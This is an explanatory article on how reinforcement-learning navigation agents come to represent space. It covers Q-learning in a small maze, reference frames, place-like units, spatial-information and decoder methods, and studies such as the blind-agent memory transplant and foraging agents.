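# What reinforcement-learning agents learn to represent about space

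## Navigation agents, reference frames and the search for an internal map

A navigation agent is a program that learns to reach places. It receives observations, chooses actions and gets a reward when it arrives, and training adjusts it to get more reward. Its designers don't build in a map, but researchers who examine trained agents often find internal activity that varies with the agent's position, the direction it faces, its destination or the shape of the surrounding rooms.

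The search for an internal map began with neuroscientists studying animals. In the early 1970s, recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, revealed neurons that fire only when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. As *From A to Z* recounts, John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel then proposed that these neurons belong to a "cognitive map", which lets the animal find short-cuts and detours it has never taken. Much of the work on artificial agents borrows its methods and vocabulary from that research. Artificial agents are easier to study in some ways, because a researcher can record every unit in the network, rebuild the surroundings at will and retrain the agent from scratch, but it is no easier to say what counts as finding a map.

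### The training loop in a small maze

A hypothetical square room has 25 cells, in five columns and five rows. Each cell is labeled by its column, counting from the west, and its row, counting from the south, so (2,1) is the second cell along the south wall. A short inner wall fills (3,3) and (3,4), which leaves 23 open cells. The north outer wall is red and the other three outer walls are white. The goal is at (5,2).

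The agent learns in a loop. It receives an observation, here the colours and distances of the surfaces in front of it. Its policy, a neural network, turns the observation into an action, such as a step to the next cell. The agent moves, or stays put if it hits a wall, then receives the next observation and a reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. After many such steps, a learning algorithm changes the network's weights in the direction that should bring more reward.

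"More reward" has an exact meaning. The quantity that training pushes up is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, an agent at (2,1) that steps east three times and then north collects its reward on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A detour of two more steps would reduce the return to about 0.59.

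A value function estimates the return in advance. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, trained their agents by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the estimate for stepping north from (5,1) into the goal rises to 0.5 the first time the agent takes that step. The next time the agent steps east from (4,1) to (5,1), it receives no reward, but the best estimate at (5,1) is now 0.5, so the estimate for the eastward step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over repeated runs, value spreads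 backwards from the goal. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, except that now and then (30% of the time in Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's simulations) it picks an action at random to keep exploring.

Other agents learn the policy and the value function at the same time. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a classic test in which a rodent swims to a hidden platform. Their actor-critic network splits into two branches, one that outputs a probability for each action and another that outputs the expected return.

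An agent often cannot tell where it is from a single observation, a condition called partial observability. In the small maze, an agent that sees only a white wall could be facing east, south or west. Memory helps, because if the agent faced the red wall a moment ago and has since turned right once, it now faces east. Liu and Borisyuk's network therefore begins with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer whose activity at one time step feeds into its activity at the next, so that the policy depends on past observations as well as the present one. The long short-term memory (LSTM) is another common layer of this kind. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's network has no recurrent memory and did not need it, because their agent had a 240-degree view of a room in which each wall had its own colour.

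The behaviour an agent learns can depend on how much information its inputs provide. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to reach given coordinates in virtual houses. In a single familiar house with fixed coordinates, the agents learned the shortest paths. In unfamiliar houses, where coordinates were measured from the agent's starting point, they learned to follow walls.

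### Egocentric and allocentric frames

An egocentric frame gives a goal's location relative to the agent's position and heading, as in "ahead" or "to the left". An allocentric frame stays fixed to the surroundings, as in "north" or "the cell (5,2)".

Converting between them takes a little arithmetic. Suppose the agent stands at (2,1) and sees a goal 3 cells ahead and 1 to the left. If it faces east, "ahead" adds to the column and "left" adds to the row, so the goal lies at (2 + 3, 1 + 1) = (5,2). If it faces north, "ahead" adds to the row and "left" subtracts from the column, so the goal lies at (2 − 1, 1 + 3) = (1,4). The view of the goal is the same in both cases. For a heading θ, measured anticlockwise from east, an agent at (x, y) that sees something a cells ahead and l cells to the left can place it at

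column = x + a cos θ − l sin θ, row = y + a sin θ + l cos θ

So the agent needs to know its own position and heading, as well as what it sees, to do the conversion.

Actions also have a reference frame. The sequence "forward, forward, forward, turn left, forward" takes an agent from (2,1) to (5,2) if it starts out facing east and to (1,4) if it starts out facing north. "East, east, east, north" ends at (5,2) whichever way the agent faces. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng treat the action frame as the agent's navigation strategy, so an agent that turns left and right is egocentric by definition, whatever its units encode. The strategy and the representation need not match. An agent that sees its goal and moves by turning can walk to it without working out that the goal is at (5,2). If the same agent had to choose between "north" and "east", it would have to take its heading into account internally.

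### Names borrowed from the brain

Researchers usually describe the units they find in agents by comparing them with neurons in mammals. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* (Barry and Burgess, 2014) reviews most of the relevant types. A place cell fires when the animal is in one region of its surroundings, the cell's place field. A head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points within a particular range of directions about 100 degrees wide. A grid cell fires at many positions that form a lattice of equilateral triangles. A border cell fires along a boundary that lies in a particular compass direction from the animal. An egocentric vector cell, described in later work, fires when a feature lies at a particular distance from the animal and in a particular direction relative to where the animal is facing. The list keeps growing, and *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells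 to Human Navigation Performance* illustrates twelve types.

Information about landmarks and walls can drive such cells, and so can information about the animal's own movement. Keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration. Barry and Burgess describe gerbils that find a missing pup in the dark and carry it straight back to the nest. If an experimenter rotates the gerbils beforehand, too slowly for them to sense, they set off in a direction that is wrong by the angle of the rotation.

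Units in a network are called "place-like", "grid-like" and so on because their activity patterns resemble those of the biological cells, though the activity may arise differently. The biological categories are not entirely clear-cut either. A place cell's firing depends on which way the animal faces in some settings but not in others, and *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* questions whether place, grid and head-direction cells form an allocentric map at all. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest treating "egocentric" and "allocentric" as a matter of degree.

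### Four things that "the agent has a map" can mean

The weakest claim is that a separate model can decode the agent's position from the network's activity. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, showed this for agents that forage in a large simulated landscape. How much this decoding means depends on the agent's inputs. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents are given their own position, so finding it in their memory would be no surprise.

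Being able to decode position from a network does not imply that single units are tuned to place, as place cells are. Suppose a network for the small maze had just two units, one whose activity equals the column number and one whose activity equals the row number. Together they give the agent's exact position, but neither has a place field.

It can also mean that one can decode which cells are open and which hold a wall, which is separate from knowing where the agent is. The two-unit network fails this test because its activity contains no information about the wall at (3,3) and (3,4).

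The most demanding use of the word "map" requires that stored information support new routes. Suppose the agent has only ever gone from (2,4) to (4,4) round the southern end of the inner wall, which takes six steps. The northern route through (3,5) takes four. If the agent had passed through (3,5) on another trip and took the northern route at the first opportunity, it would have combined pieces of experience into a route it had never travelled. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) describes survey knowledge, a term from psychology, as what allows a navigator to plan new routes.

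Wijmans and colleagues use "map" in this behavioural sense, to mean a spatial representation that enables behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They say it falls short of O'Keefe and Nadel's cognitive map. As they read it, a cognitive map would require the agent to reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it starts, and would link this ability specifically to place cells and grid cells. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether agents "have maps" disappears once each side says which of these claims it means.

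### Spatial activity maps and the sorting of units

A spatial activity map shows one unit's average activity at each position the agent visits. To make one, a researcher divides the floor into small squares, runs the trained agent with its weights frozen, records the unit's activity and the agent's position at every step, and averages the activity within each square. Researchers usually then smooth the map, because many squares hold only a few samples. Neuroscientists make similar maps for neurons by dividing the number of spikes in each square by the time the animal spent there.

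Researchers can also place an artificial agent directly at each location instead of letting it move there. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng placed their agent at every point of a 25 × 25 grid, in each of six headings, and recorded the 50 units of the layer just before the action outputs. This sampled every square equally. Liu and Borisyuk instead let their water-maze agents follow their own policies from 216 starting positions, and computed each point of a 30 × 30 grid from all the samples, giving nearby samples more weight. This is closer to how the agent uses its network, but the agent visits some squares more than others, and the averaging has to correct for this. The formula in the 2023 study, as printed, divides by the total number of time steps, so a unit with constant activity would appear more active wherever the agent lingers. The 2024 study divides by the sum of the weights, so the same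 unit would appear equally active everywhere.

Averaging a unit's activity over all headings can hide what the unit responds to, so separate maps for each heading are important. For example, a unit in the small maze might be active when the goal, fixed at (5,2), lies 3 ahead and 1 to the left of the agent. The unit is then active at (2,1) when the agent faces east and at (4,5) when it faces south. For the unit to be active when the agent faces north or west, the agent would have to stand outside the room. A map averaged over all headings shows two faint spots, which look like the two fields of a place-like unit, but the separate maps show that the field moves as the agent turns. For tasks with a visible goal, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also made a second kind of map by keeping the agent in the centre of the room and moving the goal around it. These maps show where the goal has to be, relative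 to the agent, for the unit to respond.

The researchers then sort units by thresholds. They find the peak of the map and define the field around it as the area where activity is at least 15% of the peak. If the field covers less than half the room, it counts as localised. A unit is place-like if the centre of its localised field stays within 5% of the room's size across headings, or about 14 centimetres in their standard room. It is an egocentric vector unit if the centre always lies at a fixed distance and direction relative to where the agent is facing. Further classes cover units whose fields vary in strength with heading and units that respond only to particular views. Units with neither a localised field nor directional tuning are classed as "other".

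Thresholds like these are reasonable, but others could have been chosen. A field counts as localised if it covers 49% of the room but not if it covers 51%, so changing the cut-off can change the reported share of place-like units even when the network is the same. Comparisons between agents under the same thresholds are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

### Spatial information

A single number can replace the judgement of whether a map "looks" localised. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, derived it for neurons. In the version that gives bits per spike,

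I = Σ p (r / r̄) log₂(r / r̄)

The sum runs over places, and a place where the unit has no activity adds zero. For each place, p is the share of time spent there and r is the unit's average activity there, while r̄ is the unit's average activity overall.

If the agent visits four places equally often, p is ¼ for each. A unit with activity 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere has r̄ = ¼, and r / r̄ is 4 in the active place. That gives ¼ × 4 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A unit equally active in two of the places has r̄ = ½ and a ratio of 2 in each, which gives 2 × (¼ × 2 × log₂ 2) = 1 bit. A unit equally active in all four gives 0 bits. Learning that the first unit is active picks out one place in four, which takes two yes-or-no answers, while the second unit only narrows the four places to two, which takes one.

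Skaggs and colleagues give the example of one rat neuron, an unusually clean place cell, that conveyed 1.82 bits per spike about location, 0.37 about head direction and 0.02 about running speed. The same formula works for any variable an experimenter can measure, spatial or not.

Skaggs and colleagues derived the formula by taking a time interval so short that a neuron either spikes once or stays silent. Network units have graded activity instead of spikes, so when the formula is applied to them, the result is better read as an index of selectivity than as a literal amount of information. Activity must also not be negative, or the logarithm in the formula may be undefined. Units with a floor at zero meet this requirement, but the raw outputs of an LSTM, which range from −1 to 1, do not.

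The third is the choice of units. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) uses bits per time step, which is I multiplied by r̄. For the unit active in one place of four, that gives half a bit per step. Multiplying all of its activity by ten raises this to five bits, though the unit is no more selective. A neuron's firing rate is a physical quantity, but the scale of activity in a network layer is partly arbitrary, so differences in bits per step between layers can reflect scale as well as selectivity.

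Limited sampling also inflates the score, because a unit active at random on a handful of steps will be active at only some positions and so score above zero. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* calls the plain calculation "naïve" for this reason and compares it with 1,000 shuffled versions, each made by shifting the activity in time relative to the positions. *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries* counts a neuron as a place cell if its score is higher than 95% of its own shuffled scores. About one untuned unit in twenty will pass that test by chance, so two or three passes in a layer of 50 units are weak evidence of spatial tuning.

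Low spatial information scores can also mislead. If the agent visits the 23 open cells equally often, the two units described earlier, which encode column and row, each score about 0.19 bits, while a unit active in just one cell scores 4.5 bits. Screening for high spatial information would discard the column and row units, even though together they specify the agent's location exactly.

### Decoders

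A decoder is a separate model, trained after the agent, that predicts a variable such as position from the network's activity. The agent's weights stay frozen while the decoder is trained. Because the decoder uses all the units together, it can detect information that single-unit measures miss.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied agents that foraged on a 96 × 96 grid but could see only a 9 × 11 window of it. At each time step, they saved the 512 numbers in the agent's recurrent memory along with its true position. They then fitted a ridge regression, which predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers and penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise. They trained this decoder on the first 75% of each episode, tested it on the last 25%, and compared its error with a chance baseline that uses only the average distance the agent covers. The decoder predicted allocentric position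 (here, position relative to the starting point) better than chance for moments up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. A separate decoder for egocentric coordinates did no better than chance.

That result depended on training the agents to predict their own position as well as to earn reward. When the researchers removed the prediction objective, decoding position from the agents' memory fell to chance, so reward alone had not led the agents to encode position there.

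What a good decoding score means depends on the test data. A decoder tested on later steps of the same episodes could rely on features specific to those arenas, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues also varied the number of arenas. Wijmans and colleagues used a harder test, decoding the layout of houses new to both the agent and the decoder. They also ran the same procedure on an untrained network led along the same paths, to see how much a decoder can extract without any learning by the agent. Accuracy can also be misleading, because in the small maze a decoder that labels every cell "open" is 92% accurate without identifying any walls.

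Decoding results also depend on how powerful the decoder is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on a language model in grid worlds and tried to decode what each cell contained. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network got 75.7% of cells right and a linear decoder got 39.1%. The paper concludes that the model encodes the layout nonlinearly. That may well be right, but a powerful decoder can also compute things the agent never computed. For example, if an agent's memory held only a list of its moves since the start, a strong enough decoder could add them up to get the agent's position, even if the agent had never done so. A linear decoder is less able to do this, but it can miss information that is encoded in more complex ways. Neither kind of decoder can show that the agent uses the decoded information.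 That takes a disruption test, in which the researcher damages the units and observes the agent's behaviour.

### Representational similarity analysis

The remaining method compares whole representations without decoding anything. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) characterises a representation by a table of distances, which records how different the patterns of activity are for every pair of situations. Comparing two networks' activity directly would require matching up their units, which may differ in number and have no correspondence. The tables have the same rows and columns for every network, and *Representational geometry* presents this as the method's main convenience.

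For the small maze, we would first record the activity of all units at each of the 23 open cells. For each of the 253 pairs of cells, we would then compute the correlation between the two activity patterns and subtract it from 1, so that identical patterns get a 0. We would put these values in one table and values based on a hypothesis, such as the walking distance between the cells, in a second. A rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, would then measure how similarly the two tables rank the pairs. *Establishing the cognitive signature of human brain networks derived from structural and functional connectivity* applies this method to brain scans.

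Three cells along the south wall are enough to show what this comparison measures. Cells (1,1) and (2,1) are 1 step apart, (2,1) and (5,1) are 3 apart, and (1,1) and (5,1) are 4 apart. If the network's dissimilarities for those pairs are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, they have the same order as the distances, and the rank correlation is 1. If the network instead mostly encodes what places look like, the dissimilarities might be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, because (1,1) and (5,1) are both corners and look alike. The rank correlation then drops to −0.5.

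Lin and colleagues use a related method. They average the correlation between activity patterns over all pairs of places with the same displacement, say two steps east and one north. If a layer represented space evenly, these averages would form a smooth hill, highest at zero displacement and falling off equally in every direction. A ridge or a lopsided hill means the layer represents some directions differently from others.

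Nearby places usually look alike, though, which limits what any such comparison can show. Lin and colleagues point out that in a small room with a different colour on each wall, the input already reflects the spatial arrangement, so a network can produce a map-like table from its camera input alone. They therefore used a large maze with uniform-looking walls. The same concern applies to place-like units and decoded positions, since both also appear in networks that were never trained to navigate.

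## How recurrent memory comes to hold the layout of a building

Wijmans and colleagues trained agents without vision, hearing or touch, so camera images could not be the source of any map-like activity. They then tested these "blind" agents in houses the agents had never entered. If an agent's memory contains information about the walls of such a house, the agent must have picked it up by moving around.

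### The blind agent's inputs, memory and reward

In each trial, the agent gets a goal relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. At every step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

The agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to the start. It also receives its previous action and a signal that shows how close the goal is once it lies within half a metre, because without that signal the agents did not learn to stop reliably. Because the position and heading are exact, the agent never has to work out where it is, so its success doesn't show whether it could. The inputs don't include the positions of the walls, and the agent has no bump sensor.

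The agent's memory is a three-layer LSTM. Each layer carries two lists of 512 numbers from one step to the next, for a total of 3,072 numbers. All of them start at zero in every trial, and the network's design doesn't reserve any for spatial information.

During training, every step other than stopping earns

r = (d before the step − d after the step) − 0.001

where d is the length in metres of the shortest walkable path to the goal. Stopping at the goal earns 2.5. A forward step that shortens the walk by its full 25 centimetres earns 0.249, and a turn on the spot costs 0.001. If the goal lies just behind a wall, a step straight towards it may lengthen the walk and earn a negative reward. The reward thus depends on the walls, and agents that find their way round them collect more of it. But the agent does not receive the reward as an input, and the test houses differ from the training houses,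 so the reward cannot be the source of anything the agent's memory contains about a test house.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings. They tested the agents on 1,008 trials in 18 other buildings, with goals between 1.2 and 30 metres away. They left out trials in which the agent could walk almost straight to the goal.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of the trials. To measure how direct their paths were, the researchers scored each successful trial as

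efficiency = d / max(d, l)

where d is now the shortest path from start to goal and l is the length of the path the agent took. (The paper's appendix prints "min" for "max", which would give every success full marks.) An agent that walks 16 metres when 10 would do scores 62.5%, and a failed trial scores zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9%, against 83.0% for an agent with a depth camera.

The researchers compared this with an older navigation method, the Bug algorithm, which also needs only its own position and the goal's. It heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it gets around it. The main difficulty is choosing whether to turn left or right at the wall, so the researchers used a "clairvoyant" version that always picks the better direction. The clairvoyant Bug reached every goal, but its efficiency was only 46%.

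The blind agents also spend most of their time near walls, so their advantage over the Bug must come from more than wall-following. They might have a map of the house they are in, but general knowledge of houses, such as how wide rooms tend to be, might also be enough to beat the Bug.

### Collisions and the length of memory

A blind agent can detect a wall by comparing its positions before and after a step. If it moves forward only 5 centimetres when it should have moved 25, something is in the way. To make this comparison, it has to remember its previous position.

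Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, and it was right 98% of the time. They compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing, but always answering "no collision" would also beat 50% if fewer than half of the actions caused collisions. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights. Using only those ten of the 3,072 units, the classifier was still right 96% of the time. When they plotted these units' activity, the agent's steps fell into four groups: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns.

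The ten units respond to a collision anywhere in the house, so they are not place-like units. Wijmans and colleagues did not test for place-like units, and they leave grid-like units to future work. The collision result therefore doesn't support any of the four meanings of "map", but it does show that the agent has information it could use to learn where the walls are.

To find out how far back the agent's memory reaches, the researchers reset the LSTM to zero at each step, fed in only the last k observations and let the agent act on the result. With k = 1, success fell to almost zero, even though the agent still had its position, its heading and the goal. A single observation doesn't reveal that the agent is standing against a wall. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which the agents cover 89 metres on average.

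The agents had never trained with a shortened memory, so this test may exaggerate how much memory they need. The researchers therefore trained new agents with a fixed memory length. These did better than the original agents at the same length, but even at 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, they fell short of agents with unlimited memory. We can be fairly confident that the agents use information more than 256 steps old, but less confident in the figure of 1,000.

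### Moving one agent's memory into another

In an experiment published in 1973, Emil Menzel had a chimpanzee carried around and shown where food was hidden. Once free, the animal took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing that route. Wijmans and colleagues designed a version of this experiment for neural networks.

A donor agent first walks from a start S to a goal T in an unfamiliar house. The researchers copy the 3,072 numbers in its memory at T into a recipient agent, place the recipient at S and give it the same goal. The recipient has the same design, inputs and reward as the donor, but the researchers train its weights separately, on trials that begin with a transplanted memory. No training signal passes back to the donor, so its memory contains only what its own task led it to store.

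The recipients' efficiency was 85.0%, against 62.9% for the donors. They rarely followed walls and took much more direct paths.

To measure how much of this came from the memory, the researchers used two control groups. One started with an empty memory, all zeros. The other started with the memory of an untrained LSTM, with random weights, which the researchers had led along the donor's path. Recipients of a trained memory beat both groups by 13 points in efficiency and 4 points in success. The two control groups did equally well, so the untrained LSTM's memory helped recipients no more than an empty one, even though that LSTM had received the same inputs as the donor.

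The 13-point gap between recipients and controls measures the memory's contribution better than the 22-point gap between recipients and donors. The controls must have scored about 72%, well above the donors' average of 62.9%. Part of that difference arises because the researchers could only run a recipient when the donor had reached the goal. Leaving out the donors' failures, which count as zero, would alone raise their average to about 66%.

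The researchers also trained recipients to make the return trip, from T to S, and the donor's memory helped them just as much. If the memory held a list of moves, the recipient would have to reverse the list and swap every left for a right. A trained network might learn to do that, but equal performance in both directions fits better with a memory that holds information about places.

Many donors wandered into dead ends and came back out. The researchers marked a sample of 216 trials by hand and found at least one such detour in 62% of them. The average detour took 101 steps and covered about 8 metres. To check whether recipients skipped the detours, the researchers measured the average distance from points on the donor's path to the nearest point on the recipient's path, then subtracted the same measure taken in the other direction. A detour that only the donor made raises the first number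 without changing the second. The difference was 0.52 with a trained memory, 0.21 with an empty one and 0.23 with an untrained one.

The recipients also crossed floor that the donors had not. In trials where the donor's path was less efficient than average, recipients were on average 32 centimetres from that path on the outward trip and 55 centimetres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory includes inferences about unvisited space, for example that an agent can cross a room diagonally when the donor went along two of its sides. They compare these distances with zero, the value for a recipient that copies the donor's path exactly. A comparison with the control groups would have been more informative, because a recipient with an empty memory would also stray from the donor's path.

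The transplant is the study's best evidence for a "map" in the most demanding sense, stored information that supports new routes. However, the new routes always ran between the same two endpoints. The recipients could have done just as well in both directions if the donor's memory held only its own route, with the dead ends removed and the corners cut. One way to distinguish this from knowledge of the whole house would be to send the recipient to a third place that the donor had passed.

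In another variant, the researchers removed the recipient's position and heading inputs, leaving it with only the transplanted memory and its own past actions. This is the only part of the study in which an agent has to keep track of its own position. The researchers also had to add a reward for turning in the right direction. These recipients succeeded only over short distances, often completing trips of up to 5 metres. The return trip was easier because a recipient could make progress by turning round and walking forward.

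### Reading the floor plan from memory

The transplant shows that the memory is useful to another agent, but it doesn't show what the memory contains. To find out, Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the agent's final memory into an overhead plan of where an agent could stand. The decoder only had to fill in the plan within 2.5 metres of the agent's path.

Each decoded plan's score was its overlap with the true plan, calculated as the area both mark as free divided by the area at least one marks as free. Suppose 100 squares are really free and the decoder also marks 100. If 49 of its squares are right, the two plans together cover 151 squares and the overlap is 49/151, or about 32.5%. Trained agents averaged 32.5%. The untrained network, led along the same paths, averaged 12.5%, equivalent to about 22 correct squares in this example.

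This supports calling the memory a "map" in the sense that a layout can be decoded from it, though the plans are rough and some of their content comes from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall, as in a corridor, which the agent may never have touched. The decoder had seen many plans during its own training, and Wijmans and colleagues note that it needs this general knowledge of houses as well as the agent's memory.

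A simpler explanation could also account for part of the score. If the memory recorded only the agent's path, a decoder could still mark that path and a strip on either side as free. The untrained network shows that not every LSTM keeps enough information for this, but it does not show whether the trained LSTM stores walls or just an accurate record of where the agent has been.

The agents' memory contains a record of their earlier positions. Decoders recovered an agent's position 100 steps back with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory from an unrelated trial. This is better evidence of a "map", in the weakest sense of decodable position, than decoding the present position, which the agent receives as an input. The decoders also predicted the agent's position 10 steps ahead better than chance, but they did badly further ahead, especially when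 the agent was about to turn back, presumably because it had not foreseen the dead end.

The decoders made larger errors for past positions on detours than for those elsewhere on the path. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent "forgets" its detours, and that this partly explains why recipients skip them. This makes sense given the reward, since a dead end matters little to the rest of the trip once the agent has left it. But the result may be partly due to how they measured error. They divided each error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions. A detour loops back on itself and can keep that distance small, so the same error in metres would count for more.

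If the agents do forget detours, their memory is less like a floor plan than the word "map" suggests. It would be little help to someone trying to reach the room at the dead end. Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about how the network stores the layout, and they say their results do not cover all that O'Keefe and Nadel meant by a cognitive map. They also note that their simulation had no noise in the agent's movements, that houses resemble one another, and that each trial began with a blank memory.

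### Foraging without a position input

The blind agents received their exact position at every step and could build up a layout around it. The foraging agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained in ForageWorld, a large landscape, do not receive their exact position. Each agent sees the small area around it, its inventory and its bodily state, and it has to find its way back to food and water that are out of view.

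Each episode takes place in a new landscape. Cows, the food, appear at fixed points and drift away. Their number is limited, so an agent that eats in one place eventually has to move on. Lakes never run dry. Predators chase any agent they can see. The reward depends on the agent's levels of health, food, drink and energy. An agent with all four above half of their maximum receives 0.5 per step, and each level that falls below half reduces this by 0.2.

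When the researchers replaced the agents' recurrent memory, a GRU, with a layer that has no memory, performance dropped sharply. Agents without memory often got stuck moving in small loops, and they died much sooner.

Agents with memory began each episode by exploring in widening loops around their starting point. Later they returned to food patches by fairly direct routes. Their weights did not change within an episode, so they must have relied on the activity in their recurrent memory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues examined 7,978 such returns by five agents, using a regression to predict whether an agent would choose a patch based on its history there. The two strongest predictors were how recently the agent had visited the patch and how many cows it had seen there. Agents also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators, but that effect was much weaker. The regression did not include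 distance, so the preference for recently visited patches may partly be a preference for nearby ones.

Removing the position-prediction objective left a linear decoder unable to recover anything about position, but it changed the agents' behaviour much less. Their movements looked similar, and they performed worse only in large landscapes. An agent can evidently forage well in a small landscape without storing its position in a linearly decodable form, though position seems to matter more in a large one.

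### Remembering a cue, in agents and in rats

Some tasks require memory but no knowledge of the layout. In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) compared recurrent agents with feedforward agents, which have no memory, on a task that rats had also learned. The rats started from the north or south arm of a plus-shaped maze, with the opposite arm blocked, and found a reward at the end of one of the two side arms. Under the egocentric rule, the reward was always on the animal's right. Under the allocentric rule, it stayed in the same place, so the animal had to turn right from the south arm and left from the north.

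The simulated agent sees a patch of 3 × 3 squares. Cues near the start show which arm it is in, but they are out of sight by the time it reaches the junction. The recurrent agent, with a GRU layer of 50 units, learned both rules. The feedforward agent learned to turn right every time, which is correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting arm but performs at chance on the allocentric rule. Larger views of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares did not solve the problem. The feedforward agent also learned both rules when it could see the whole maze at every step.

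The recurrent layer also needed training. When Pedamonti and colleagues froze its weights and trained only the rest of the network, the agent failed to master all the tasks. A fully trained recurrent agent could handle corridors of up to 32 steps after training on corridors of 4, so it had not simply learned to turn after a set number of moves.

Memory also affected single units. Units in the recurrent agents with the small view had higher spatial information than units in the feedforward agents, and their active regions were more compact. They also scored higher than units in recurrent agents that could see the whole maze. This is evidence of a "map" in the sense of units tuned to place, which the blind-agent study did not examine. However, the difference between recurrent and feedforward agents with the small view is only modestly significant (p = 0.02), and the test treats each unit as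 an independent sample, although units in the same network learn together.

Pedamonti and colleagues then compared the agents with recordings from 612 neurons in CA1, a region of the rat hippocampus. They split the population's activity into parts that vary with the current rule, with time during the trial and with whether the choice was correct. The recurrent agent with the small view matched the rats better than the feedforward agent did on rule and time, and about equally well on correctness.

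Feedforward agents that could see the whole maze solved the task but matched the rats no better than the feedforward agent that failed it, so failing the task does not by itself explain the poor match. Recurrent agents with the full view matched the rats' activity on rule and time less well than those with the small view, although they were slightly closer to the rats in how long they spent at each point of the maze.

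The agents and the rats switch between rules differently, which weakens the comparison. Each agent has a separate set of outputs for each rule, and the researchers select the right set, whereas the rats had to discover the current rule by trial and error. The task also requires little memory. An agent only has to retain which arm it started from, so its success shows that recurrence helps under partial observability, but not that the agent has stored the shape of the maze.

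*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated drone that has to avoid other aircraft. A version with an LSTM completed every stage of training, up to ten intruding aircraft, while a version without memory did not. From the LSTM's activity, linear decoders could read the drone's position and its distance to the nearest intruder. They were best at predicting the drone's next action, which is expected because the network computes the action from the same activity.

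## How the format of sensory input changes what is learned

In an appendix, Wijmans and colleagues compared the blind agents, which could learn about a building only through their own movements, with agents that had a camera. They found no convincing evidence that the memory of the agents with cameras contained at least as much about the layout, even though these agents received the same information plus the view.

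### Decoding the layout from a sighted agent

The researchers studied a trained agent that received its exact position and heading and had a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. They could not repeat the memory transplant because a sighted agent already takes nearly the shortest path, so receiving another agent's memory would improve it little. They still trained a decoder to draw the floor plan from the agent's final memory, and again used an untrained network for comparison.

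The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained agent, 42.9% against 40.1%, on the measure the researchers had used for the blind agents, which was the overlap between the decoded and the true plan. (The paper prints the two figures in the opposite order to the names, but states that the untrained network did better.) The researchers then tried balanced accuracy, the average of the decoder's accuracy on free squares and its accuracy on blocked squares. The trained agent scored higher on this measure, 61.8% against 53.1%.

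The two measures can disagree because a decoder can score well on overlap without locating any walls. Suppose 40 of 100 squares are free. A decoder that marks every square as free has an overlap of 40% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%, since it gets all the free squares right and all the blocked ones wrong. A decoder that marks 30 squares as free, 20 of them correctly, also has an overlap of 40% but a balanced accuracy of about 67%. The untrained network's balanced accuracy of 53.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its overlap score is probably high largely because the decoder marks too many squares as free. The trained agent's memory seems to contain some information about the layout, but this decoder could recover only a little of it.

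The sighted agent's 40.1% is not comparable with the blind agents' 32.5%, because the test buildings were different and the overlap a decoder can reach by guessing depends on how much of the floor is free. The sighted agent also came from earlier work, with a large vision network and different training buildings, so the camera was not the only difference.

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that map-building emerges only when the learning problem has no simpler solution. A blind agent that forgets where a wall is may walk into it again. A sighted agent can turn, see a doorway and go through it, so it can get its reward while remembering much less.

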